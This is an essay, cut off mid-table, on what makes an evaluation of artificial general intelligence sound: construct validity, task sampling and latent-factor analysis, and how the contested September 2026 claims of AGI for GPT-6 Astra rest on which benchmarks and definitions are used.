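# What makes an AGI evaluation sound, and how benchmarks steer AI research

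## What an AGI evaluation is and what has been asked of it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means an AI system with abilities as broad as a person's, but researchers disagree on a more exact definition. An AGI evaluation is a procedure meant to show how close a system is to AGI. It usually relies on one or more benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a scoring rule, that let researchers compare systems. Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of machine intelligence in 1950. Many others have followed, but no test is generally accepted.

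In September 2026 two executives announced that AGI was here. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Before the launch, he had said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the model to cross "most people's AGI threshold" might be the previous one, Astra or the next. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September that AGI had arrived. He had made much the same announcement in March, according to Kahn's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026).

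Sceptics answered quickly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that he expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and was about to supply many more chips. That financial interest does not make Huang's claim false. Forrester, a consultancy, accused independent critics of moving the goalposts, arguing that several of the tasks Marcus now insists on look more like superintelligence than AGI. Unless somebody fixes a definition in advance, either side can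 shift the threshold to suit itself.

The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, gave a more useful response on 10 September in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It observed that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. The Next Web reported that Brockman meant the definition in OpenAI's charter, roughly systems that are generally smarter than humans, which would supply a definition but no test or threshold. The society then compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers had proposed over the decades.

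The comparison is instructive mostly because it shows that many of the older proposals have no score for Astra. OpenAI had reported 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use; and 41.4% on AutomationBench. But for Turing's test and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must produce something its designers cannot explain, the society's table lists only "Prior GPT evidence" instead of a result for Astra. Other proposed dimensions of intelligence had no direct result for Astra.

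### From a definition to a verdict in six steps

An item is a single question or task in a benchmark. A harness is the software around a model during a test, which passes it inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. An evaluation moves from an idea of intelligence to a published conclusion in six steps: defining intelligence, choosing tasks, running the test, scoring the items, combining the scores and interpreting the result.

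Evaluators have to define what they want to measure. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) equates AGI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, so it takes ten domains of cognition from a psychological theory of human abilities. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson preferred to ask what share of human jobs machines could do. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, a definition that makes no reference to people. A system might do well by one of these definitions and poorly by another. For instance, a model with an adult's reasoning but no body would be unable to do many human jobs.

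Designers next choose a sample of tasks to represent the rest, because nobody can test everything that a definition covers. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this limit for their own definition, which covers infinitely many environments, while any practical test can use only finitely many.

Running the system means giving it the items under particular conditions, such as a harness, tools, a time limit and a budget. These conditions can change the score considerably. ARC Prize, the foundation behind a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same Astra model under two harnesses. It also matters which system did the work. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, a stronger internal model generated the proof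 and Astra formalised and verified it. As the AGI Society remarked, abilities spread over several systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra.

Evaluators score each output using an answer key, a checking program or a judge, who may be a person or another AI model, and then combine the scores. *A Definition of AGI* gives OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) an overall score of 27% and GPT-5 (2025) 57%. The totals don't show that the models are strong in areas that depend on knowledge but very weak in long-term memory storage.

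The last step is to interpret the number by comparing it with other systems, with people or with a threshold. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage set a threshold in advance, requiring a system to complete at least eight of ten very different tasks to provide strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

Huang and Brockman offered an interpretation but very little of what should come before it. By contrast, OpenAI's official launch posts listed benchmark results and did not use the term AGI, according to The Next Web. In both cases, the argument connecting the scores to the term AGI is missing.

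### Why Turing's test was not enough

Turing deliberately avoided defining intelligence because he thought the word "intelligent" was too unclear to argue over. He proposed an imitation game instead, in which a machine counts as intelligent if human judges, conversing by typed text, cannot tell it from a person. Brockman told Stratechery that this was a smart way to sidestep the question. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, also thought the move was clever, but complained that the test reveals almost nothing about what intelligence is.

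The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle raised a different objection, arguing that a machine might pass the test without any real intelligence, for example by looking up its replies in an unimaginably large table. This is a fair point about the concept of intelligence, but a poor reason to prefer another test, because the same table could pass any test that looks only at behaviour, including the one Legg and Hutter propose. Legg and Hutter readily accept this, since they want a machine that succeeds across a huge range of environments, however it does so.

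The more damaging objection to the Turing test is that a machine could be intelligent without passing it. The test rewards detailed imitation of people, including faked typing errors and slow arithmetic, so it measures how humanlike a machine seems. It also gives only a pass or fail, which is little help to a researcher whose system is nowhere near passing. The verdict varies with the judges, who have mistaken plainly unintelligent programs for people and, at least once, a person for a machine, because they thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

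### Three lists of desired properties

In looking for an alternative to Turing's test, Legg and Hutter first considered how psychologists judge tests of human intelligence. Such a test should give about the same score when the same person retakes it. The examiner's manner should not affect the result, and the test should not cost too much. Above all, it should measure what its makers say it measures. One sign that it does is that scores predict something beyond the test, such as later success at school.

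From there they arrived at twelve criteria for a test of machine intelligence. The test should measure intelligence itself, not a related quantity or only part of it (valid), and give its result as a number or set of numbers on an absolute scale (informative). It should cover everything from very low to superhuman intelligence (wide range) and apply to any agent, from a fly to a learning algorithm (general). It should directly measure the ability to learn and adapt over time (dynamic). It should not favor any culture or species (unbiased) or use humans as the standard (universal), and new technology should not force it to change (fundamental). It should be specified exactly, ideally in mathematical terms (formal), with no part left open (fully defined), and its scores should not depend on a judge's opinion (objective). It should also be quick and automatic to run (practical).

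Their own candidate shows how hard it is to have all twelve. They define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ. V is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that computes that environment. Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for most. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low value, because it excels in one complicated environment and fails almost everywhere else. That seems right. The trouble is that no procedure can compute K. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the definition cannot serve as a test until somebody finds a computable substitute. So a proposal of the greatest possible generality fails, as it stands, on practicality.

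In *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, McPherson (2021) later used the same criteria to compare single pass-or-fail tasks, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, with benchmarks made of many items. He found benchmarks superior on every criterion. His case is strong on some of them, because a number allows comparisons that a bare pass does not, and one task is little evidence of adaptability. But much of the rest of his argument is about what benchmark designers could do, such as keeping the tasks secret, specifying everything in mathematics and dispensing with human supervision. A given benchmark may not have these features, which are often hard to achieve for tasks worth testing.

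Rohrer (2010), in *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark*, started from the needs of a research community, so his seven characteristics are practical. Fitness means that success on the benchmark solves the right problem. A company that measures employee welfare by counting reported injuries lacks fitness, because it could get a perfect score by having nobody do any work. Breadth requires success across many kinds of problem. Specificity, a slightly misleading name, requires a quantitative result. The benchmark should be cheap to apply (low cost), and someone with only a high-school diploma should be able to understand what it measures (simplicity). It should give meaningful results for both primitive and advanced systems (range) and reward performance on a task regardless of the method the machine uses (task focus).

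Rohrer wrote that a benchmark nobody can compute has no practical value, however excellent it is otherwise, so he would have objected to Υ as a working measure. He also doubted that the field would ever settle on a single benchmark, and thought it better to adopt several useful ones than to wait. One reason for his caution was that researchers may be tempted to recommend benchmarks on which their own systems will do well.

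Feng, Jin and colleagues wrote *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) with large language models in mind. Their chapter on evaluation opens with the computer scientist David Patterson's remark that benchmarks shape a field "for better or worse", and it sorts the desired properties of an evaluation into three groups.

A comprehensive evaluation should be both diverse and general. Diversity means using many items, varied in domain, type and format, to cover as many real applications as possible. Generality means testing the model on similar tasks it has not seen, perhaps with a few worked examples. Feng and colleagues say these two aims generally conflict.

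Fairness has three parts. Unbiasedness means that the test should not favour a particular field of knowledge or prejudice. Dynamism means changing the test so that a model cannot succeed through contamination (the presence of test items or answers in its training data) or by recognising fixed patterns. Openness means making the procedure and data transparent, so that others can repeat and understand the results. It also means balancing public and hidden items to make the test harder to game.

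Efficiency covers autonomy and low variance. Autonomy removes most human labour, which cuts the cost of each evaluation and makes larger and longer tests feasible. Low variance lets researchers make statistically significant comparisons between systems with modest resources.

They then name six difficulties for anyone trying to build such a test:

- Non-standard output: a model may produce a three-dimensional scene or a program, and no single metric captures a program's speed, readability and style together.
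- Output space explosion: a request for a story has a vast number of acceptable answers, some better than others.
- Subjective feedback: two users may feel quite differently about the same agent, which matters a great deal if its job is emotional support.
- Long feedback loops: the success of a search engine depends partly on what people buy afterwards and whether they are satisfied, and a robot that monitors a patient may need observation over a long period.
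- Complicated environment setup: robotics and self-driving tests need surroundings that somebody must generate and verify, often under physical constraints.
- Super-evaluation: once a system surpasses people, people struggle to check its work.

Feng and colleagues place some hope for super-evaluation in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify a mathematical proof line by line. OpenAI similarly had Astra formalise and verify the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, but nothing comparable to Lean exists for checking a business plan.

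### Where the properties belong, and where they collide

The three lists use some of the same words with different meanings, so they look more alike than they are. Legg and Hutter call a test "general" if any agent can take it, while for Feng and colleagues generality concerns tasks that the model has not met before. Legg and Hutter's "dynamic" test measures learning during the test, whereas dynamism in the later list is meant to guard against memorised answers. A benchmark that replaced all its questions every month could therefore be dynamic in the later sense without measuring learning.

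The table assigns each property to the step of the pipeline that it chiefly governs. Some would fit in two places.

| Step | Legg and Hutter | Rohrer | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define | valid, universal, fundamental, formal | fitness | – |
| Choose tasks | dynamic, unbiased, fully defined | breadth | diversity, generality, unbiasedness, dynamism |
| Run | general, practical | low cost | autonomy, openness |
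| Score | objective | task focus | – |
| Combine | informative | specificity | – |
| Interpret | wide range | range, simplicity | low variance |

Feng and colleagues list nothing equivalent to "valid" or "fitness", so a test could satisfy everything on their list and still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for whether a score is evidence about the ability in question. Feng and colleagues also name no property for scoring, although at least four of their six difficulties arise there. Legg and Hutter rank repeatability high among their requirements for human tests but omit it from their twelve properties. None of the lists requires a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same items, even though Rohrer recalls a proposed reasoning benchmark that went wrong because its proponents did not properly know how people performed on it.

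Trying to meet all the requirements in the table at once creates other problems. Openness requires that outsiders can inspect the items, but published items end up in training data, and models can then score well from memory. Keeping the items secret avoids this, but everyone must then trust the organisation that holds them. Feng and colleagues recommend a balance between public and hidden data but don't specify what it should be.

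Broad evaluations are expensive because every new kind of task needs items, an environment and a way to mark the results. The kinds that add most to breadth, such as physical work or month-long projects, are among the most expensive. Tests that run autonomously are cheaper, but designers who insist on autonomy will tend to choose tasks that a program can mark, which are a narrow selection of what people do. Legg and Hutter described a similar problem in human testing, where tests of learning need far more interaction with an examiner than written papers do and leave more room for the examiner's bias. They hoped to avoid this by automating the examiner.

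New items protect a test from memorisation but make this year's score harder to compare with last year's, unless someone shows that the old and new items are equally difficult. The definition can stay fixed while the items change, which respects Legg and Hutter's wish for a fundamental test, but each new set of items then has to be matched for difficulty.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether to measure machines against people. Legg and Hutter did not want to use humans as the standard, but AGI in the ordinary sense is a comparison with people, and *A Definition of AGI* borrows its tests from human psychology. Legg and Hutter had warned against such borrowing. Designers of human tests can assume that test-takers have more than a set of special tricks for answering IQ questions, but someone evaluating a machine has to establish this as part of the evaluation.

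## Validity: whether a score measures general intelligence

Nobody can observe general intelligence directly, so an evaluator has to infer it from answers, finished tasks and game scores. Psychologists have the same problem with traits such as openness to experience. They call what they are trying to infer a construct, hence the term construct validity, which goes back to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl.

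How well a score supports a claim depends on how ambitious the claim is. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) consider GSM8K, a set of word problems in school arithmetic, generally valid as a test of grade-school maths. They are less comfortable with treating its scores as evidence of logical reasoning. Treating them as evidence of general intelligence would require a much larger inference.

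Psychologists distinguish several kinds of evidence for validity, and each has a counterpart in AI testing:

- Face validity: the test looks like a test of the right thing. GSM8K looks like a maths test. This is weak evidence, because the test would look just the same if a model had memorised the answers.
- Content validity: the items represent all the important parts of the construct. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, contains 500 bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects, and according to the research institute Epoch AI it mainly tests the fixing of simple bugs. Software engineers also design systems and work out what a client wants.
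- Ecological validity: the test resembles the setting where people would use the ability. One shopping benchmark has this in part, since its designers collected requests from real people but had models carry them out on a mock website.
- Predictive validity: scores forecast performance outside the test. A coding benchmark has it if high-scoring models go on to save programmers time.
- Criterion validity: scores agree with a standard that people already accept. If a program marks code automatically, its marks should match the judgement of experienced programmers.
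- Convergent validity: scores agree with those from other tests of the same construct. A model that is above average on one maths benchmark should be above average on another.
- Discriminant validity: scores agree less well with tests of other constructs. If maths scores tracked scores on a history quiz just as closely, there would be little reason to think that the maths test measured mathematics in particular.

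### Three definitions and one model

This evidence can support a claim about AGI only once someone specifies which construct they mean by the term. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted by Fletcher and Khan (2026) in *Pathways to AGI*. Under that definition, the construct is success at paid work, so a valid test would have to sample jobs, presumably in proportion to their value. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed a similar test, which he calls the "Economic Turing Test". An AI agent passes it for a job if an employer hires the agent without knowing that it is an AI. Mann's threshold for transformative AI is passing for half of all jobs, weighted by money. Fletcher and Khan point out that definitions of this sort leave unclear whether the AI should be compared with the best person for each task,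 an average one or one picked at random.

François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. A system that mastered most jobs through enormous amounts of practice could satisfy OpenAI's definition but rate poorly under his.

*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, proposes a third approach, which rates systems separately on performance and generality. Performance runs from "emerging", roughly the level of an unskilled person, through "competent", at least as good as the median skilled adult, to "superhuman". Generality describes whether a system reaches a level in one narrow area or across a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. A chess program can therefore be superhuman without being anywhere near AGI. Fletcher and Khan find this separation useful, but object that it does not settle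 which tasks should count or how to sample them.

GPT-6 Astra fares differently under these definitions. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the September announcements, collects much of the relevant evidence. Astra could work alone for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. Few employers would accept either rate, so it is hard to see how Astra outperforms people at most paid work. It does much better by Chollet's definition. On 96% of the levels in ARC's unfamiliar games, it needed fewer actions than the median person, and on average it needed about half as many. But Huxiu notes that Astra invented a shorthand for each game and then discarded it, so what it had learned did not accumulate.

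Under DeepMind's approach, the answer depends on the ability being tested. In March 2026, a later DeepMind framework, which divides cognition into ten faculties, described the leading models of the time as ahead of most people in mathematics, factual recall and pattern recognition, but behind in learning from new experience, keeping track of a long conversation and reading social situations. If Astra is similarly uneven, its overall level depends on how many abilities must reach a given level before the whole system is rated at that level.

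Huxiu argues that the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived proves that it hasn't, since crossing the threshold would end the argument. I don't think this follows, because people who define AGI differently can go on disagreeing whatever the model does.

Within ten days, three OpenAI executives gave different answers about whether the company had reached AGI. Sam Altman said it was not quite there, Mark Chen said it had come 80% of the way, and Brockman said the AGI era had begun.

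A precise definition can still have poor validity. According to leaked documents that Fletcher and Khan cite, Microsoft and OpenAI once agreed that AGI would require $100 billion in profits. Accountants can measure profit fairly exactly, but it depends on prices, competitors and the number of customers, so a mediocre system with a huge market could qualify before a much more capable one. Huxiu reports that in April 2026 the companies replaced the AGI conditions in their contract with fixed dates.

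### How often designers make the case

Bean and colleagues studied how well benchmark designers justify their tests. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, and screening by a language model left 522. Twenty-nine experts checked these and coded the 445 that introduced a relevant benchmark.

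They found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they set out to measure. But 47.8% of those definitions were contested, such as those of "harmlessness", so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Evidence of construct validity was offered by 53.4%, a generous count because it includes authors who simply suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Fewer made comparisons that could have revealed a problem: 35.2% compared their results with a similar benchmark, 32.4% with a human baseline and 31.2% with a more realistic setting.

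These percentages are approximate because the two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately. Their average kappa was .524, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Whether a definition is contested is partly a matter of opinion, but the coding would have to be very wrong for most benchmarks to be well justified. A bigger limitation is that the review may miss benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

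Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define the construct, measure its parts separately, and keep other abilities from affecting the score. For example, 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed demand a particular output format, which a model may get wrong even when it has solved the problem. Items should also represent the whole range of possible tasks, which is harder to achieve with reused material. The AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators, uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so success on it does not predict success with larger numbers. Designers who reuse old items should explain such limitations.

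The other recommendations are to prepare for contamination, compare models with proper statistics, analyse the errors and justify every choice from definition to claim. Error analysis is a particularly direct check on validity. A reasoning test is probably measuring reasoning if models fail it because they reason badly, but not if they fail because they misread the instructions. GSM8K's designers did not do this analysis. Bean and colleagues also recommend that they separate the demands of reading from those of logic, and let the model answer with a mathematical expression that the scoring program evaluates, so that arithmetic slips do not count as failures of reasoning.

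### Separating an ability from a score

Evaluators can check convergent and discriminant validity with nothing more than the scores of many models on many tests. The usual tool is the latent factor model, which psychologists developed for human tests. In its simplest form:

score = loading × ability + error

The ability is latent, meaning that nobody observes it. The loading measures how strongly the ability is connected to the score on a particular test. The error includes anything specific to that test, such as confusing wording or a wrong answer in the key. With several tests and abilities, the equation becomes x = Lf + e, where x is a list of one model's scores, f is a list of its abilities and L is a table of loadings. The evaluator knows only x and estimates the rest from the correlations between tests.

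Suppose there are two maths tests and a coding test, with all scores and abilities on a standard scale. Maths test A has a loading of 0.9 on mathematical ability, maths test B has a loading of 0.8, and the coding test has a loading of 0.9 on coding ability. If the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings and the correlation between the abilities they measure. The maths tests measure the same ability, so they should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If mathematical and coding ability correlate at 0.4, test A and the coding test should correlate at only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 0.32. The last column of this invented example shows the correlations to expect if a single factor lies behind all three tests.

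| Pair of tests | Two separate abilities | One common factor |
|---|---|---|
| Maths A and maths B | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Maths A and coding | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Maths B and coding | 0.29 | 0.72 |

The two maths tests correlate equally strongly in both columns, so checking only convergent validity would not reveal the difference. In the column with one common factor, however, test A correlates more strongly with the coding test than with the other maths test, so the scores are no evidence of a distinct mathematical ability.

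Ilić and Gignac (2024) found that a common factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in the scores of 591 language models. They called it "Artificial General Ability", by analogy with the general factor that psychologists infer from human intelligence tests. But larger models, meaning those with more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), tend to do better at nearly everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suspected that the factor mostly reflected size.

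Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, which range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. An ordinary latent factor model produced one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variance that the tasks shared and rose with model size. Kearns then used a factor model that let size influence the abilities and related abilities to scores by an S-shaped curve, since multiple-choice scores level off near chance at the bottom and 100% at the top. This produced three factors instead, which explained 41%, 36% and 14%. They corresponded roughly to counting and simple parsing, to reasoning and common sense, and to keeping track of many steps. Kearns concluded that the general factor was an illusion produced by size.

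The results don't quite support this conclusion. A version with the S-shaped curve but without size gave almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve seems to account for most of the result. All three factors also still rose with size. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores on each task, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The large remaining correlation could reflect better training data, a real general ability or something else. The new model also predicted scores on withheld tasks somewhat better than a rival method, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Kearns does establish that a strong common factor is not, by itself, evidence of general intelligence.

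### Outcomes outside the benchmark

Correlations between benchmarks cannot show whether any of them predicts useful work. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested the link between benchmark scores and useful work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The best models of early 2025 could fix 40–52% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified by themselves, so they seemed likely to save programmers time.

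The trial involved 16 experienced developers and 246 real tasks in large software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. The developers described each task in advance, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on it. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of nearly 40%.

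The benchmark badly failed to predict the trial's result, though the two did not measure quite the same thing. On SWE-bench the model works alone on a bug in someone else's project, whereas the trial measured how much AI helped people who already knew the code extremely well. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might well be useful in other settings, and that later models might speed up the same developers.

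Later models probably did save developers time. METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and others declined to take part at all. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse.

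METR also examined the scoring of SWE-bench Verified, which counts a change to a program as correct if it passes automatic tests. In a study published in March, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes. METR counted a 68% approval rate as a score of 100%, so a model with 34% of its changes approved would score 50%.

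Even after this adjustment, the approval rate was about 24 percentage points below the automatic score. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some objections were about style, but other changes broke other code or did not fix the bug. The comparison disadvantages the models, which had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. The newest model in the study also dates from late 2025. METR claims only that a score of 60% does not mean a model can resolve 60% of real issues, not that AI is incapable of writing acceptable code.

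How well a benchmark predicts real-world results also depends on which result is measured. A study described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* found that developers with AI wrote much more code, but the amount of new software they released did not increase as much. A benchmark could therefore predict the amount of code well and the amount of finished software poorly.

METR's more recent *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids some of the problems of the developer trials. Every participant did the same job, making a training script run faster, so nobody could hold back tasks. METR randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. But this was a pilot with a single task, and it compared only the two models, so it cannot show how much either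 helps compared with no AI.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong describes how Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work. None of them met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. The index may still rank the models correctly, but a claim of AGI is a claim that the best model is good enough, which is harder to show than how the models rank.

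### Closed tests and open problems

Fletcher and Khan argue more generally that most benchmarks test competence in "closed worlds", where the task is fully specified. People often show their intelligence most clearly when goals conflict, information is missing and norms are ambiguous. Since a claim of AGI implies an ability to cope with such conditions, they regard benchmark results as probably necessary to support the claim but never sufficient.

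They offer little data for this, but other researchers' findings support them. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, which works only if the designer already knows the right answer, and 40.7% used nothing else. METR (2026) similarly found Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up "on verifiable tasks", yet thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Lorica (2026), summarizing another METR assessment in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, but that it was unclear how far this applied to messier work. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence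 that METR found most informative.

Evaluators can test problems that are open in the sense that nobody has solved them, but such problems can still be closed in Fletcher and Khan's sense, which means well specified. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved ten open problems in mathematics, with proofs that a computer could check. The model could not have looked up the answers, because nobody had known them, but the problems were fully specified.

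Testing models on underspecified problems is harder but possible. Huxiu describes a demonstration in which OpenAI asked two models to build a job-search website for someone changing careers. The older model worked for more than 13 minutes and delivered a site. The newer model, Astra, stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to move into. A company's own demonstration proves little, but an independent evaluator could build a test from many such requests and check whether models ask about the things that matter. METR (2026) has already assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 with a task called Sunlight, in which a model carries out open-ended research and writes a report. Epoch AI's trial on its own work is another step toward such tests.

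Open-ended tests are harder to score consistently. In a METR study, maintainers rejected almost a third of the changes that their own projects had once accepted, even though those changes were fixes for specific bugs. Judges of an open-ended report could easily disagree more.

Sampling is a deeper problem. A designer can list the bugs in twelve Python projects and pick 500 of them, but nobody has a list of all the situations that might arise in an open world. Testing a system on more open problems makes a claim of AGI more plausible, but the claim still depends on an argument that the tested situations are like the untested ones.

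## Coverage: which tasks to include and how to combine the scores

Every benchmark is a sample from a larger space of tasks. The score indicates performance on the other tasks only if the sample resembles them, so how the designer chooses the tasks matters at least as much as how many there are.

The easiest method is convenience sampling, which means using whatever is already available, such as an old exam or an existing benchmark. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 12.3% relied on it entirely. In targeted sampling, designers describe the space of possible tasks and then choose items from different parts of it. To test how well models can combine conflicting opinions, for example, they might collect news reports that disagree. At least 55.2% of the benchmarks used some targeted sampling. It ensures that every category on the designer's list is represented, but it misses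 categories the designer didn't think of. In random sampling, designers define the space and then draw items from it at random. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used it at all, and 7.0% used nothing else.

The main advantage of random sampling is that its error is easy to calculate. If a model can do 40% of the tasks in a space, its score on 100 random tasks will fall between about 30% and 50% in 95 cases out of 100. This calculation doesn't work for a convenience sample. For example, ten thousand old exam questions measure performance on old exam questions very precisely, but they may be a poor measure of anything else. Bean and colleagues note that a small, well-designed set can be more valid than a large one.

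Drawing tasks at random requires a list of tasks, or at least a rule for generating them. No such list exists for general intelligence, so researchers have proposed three substitutes: every environment a computer could simulate, the mental abilities psychologists find in people, and the work people do for pay.

### Every computable environment

*Universal Intelligence* includes by far the largest range of tasks. It treats each task as an environment, which is anything that receives an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. Almost any game, exam or problem fits this definition. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, then sees the coins and wins a dollar if the guess was right. Always guessing one is the best policy if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, an intelligent player would eventually notice and change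 the guess.

Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), adds up the reward V that an agent π can expect in every computable environment μ, with less weight for environments that need a longer program. They include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so they don't have to choose how much to discount later rewards. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ on a chosen computer, called the reference machine.

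There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter choose the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data, so simpler environments get more weight. They point out that ordinary intelligence tests also reward using this principle. Someone who continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 gets the mark, although a more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58. Under their weighting, an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. A crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would outscore the chess computer Deep Blue, because it can do well in many simple environments.

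K cannot be computed because finding the shortest program for an environment would mean running every shorter candidate to see what it does. Some candidates never stop, and Turing proved that no general procedure can identify all of them. A longer search may find a shorter program, but the searcher cannot in general know that it is the shortest. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) therefore calls the measure "only asymptotically computable".

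Even a perfect calculation would depend on the reference machine, because changing the machine changes K, and each extra bit of K halves a weight. Legg and Hutter did not think this mattered much, because K changes by at most a fixed number of bits, which should be small for any reasonable machine. However, a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly the choice of reference machine can distort the scores. For any policy that a computer can follow, however foolish, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent sticks to the policy but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. One can build a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program and so gets most of the weight. The foolish policy can then score arbitrarily close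 to the maximum, and AIXI, a theoretical agent with the highest possible score on the original machine, can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". Their machines are contrived, but nobody has found an agreed way to choose a natural one.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor, which gives less weight to environments that take longer programs to describe. I think this is a serious objection for anyone who wants to test for AGI. An environment that contains an angry customer would need an enormously long program, so calming the customer would count for practically nothing.

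### Human mental abilities

*A Definition of AGI* covers only human cognitive abilities. Its ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over more than a century by looking for groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. Each ability contributes up to 10 points to an "AGI Score", and 100 points means AGI.

| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
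|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | understanding a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | finding the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | reordering a list held in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
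| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | spotting what is wrong in a picture | 0 | 4 |
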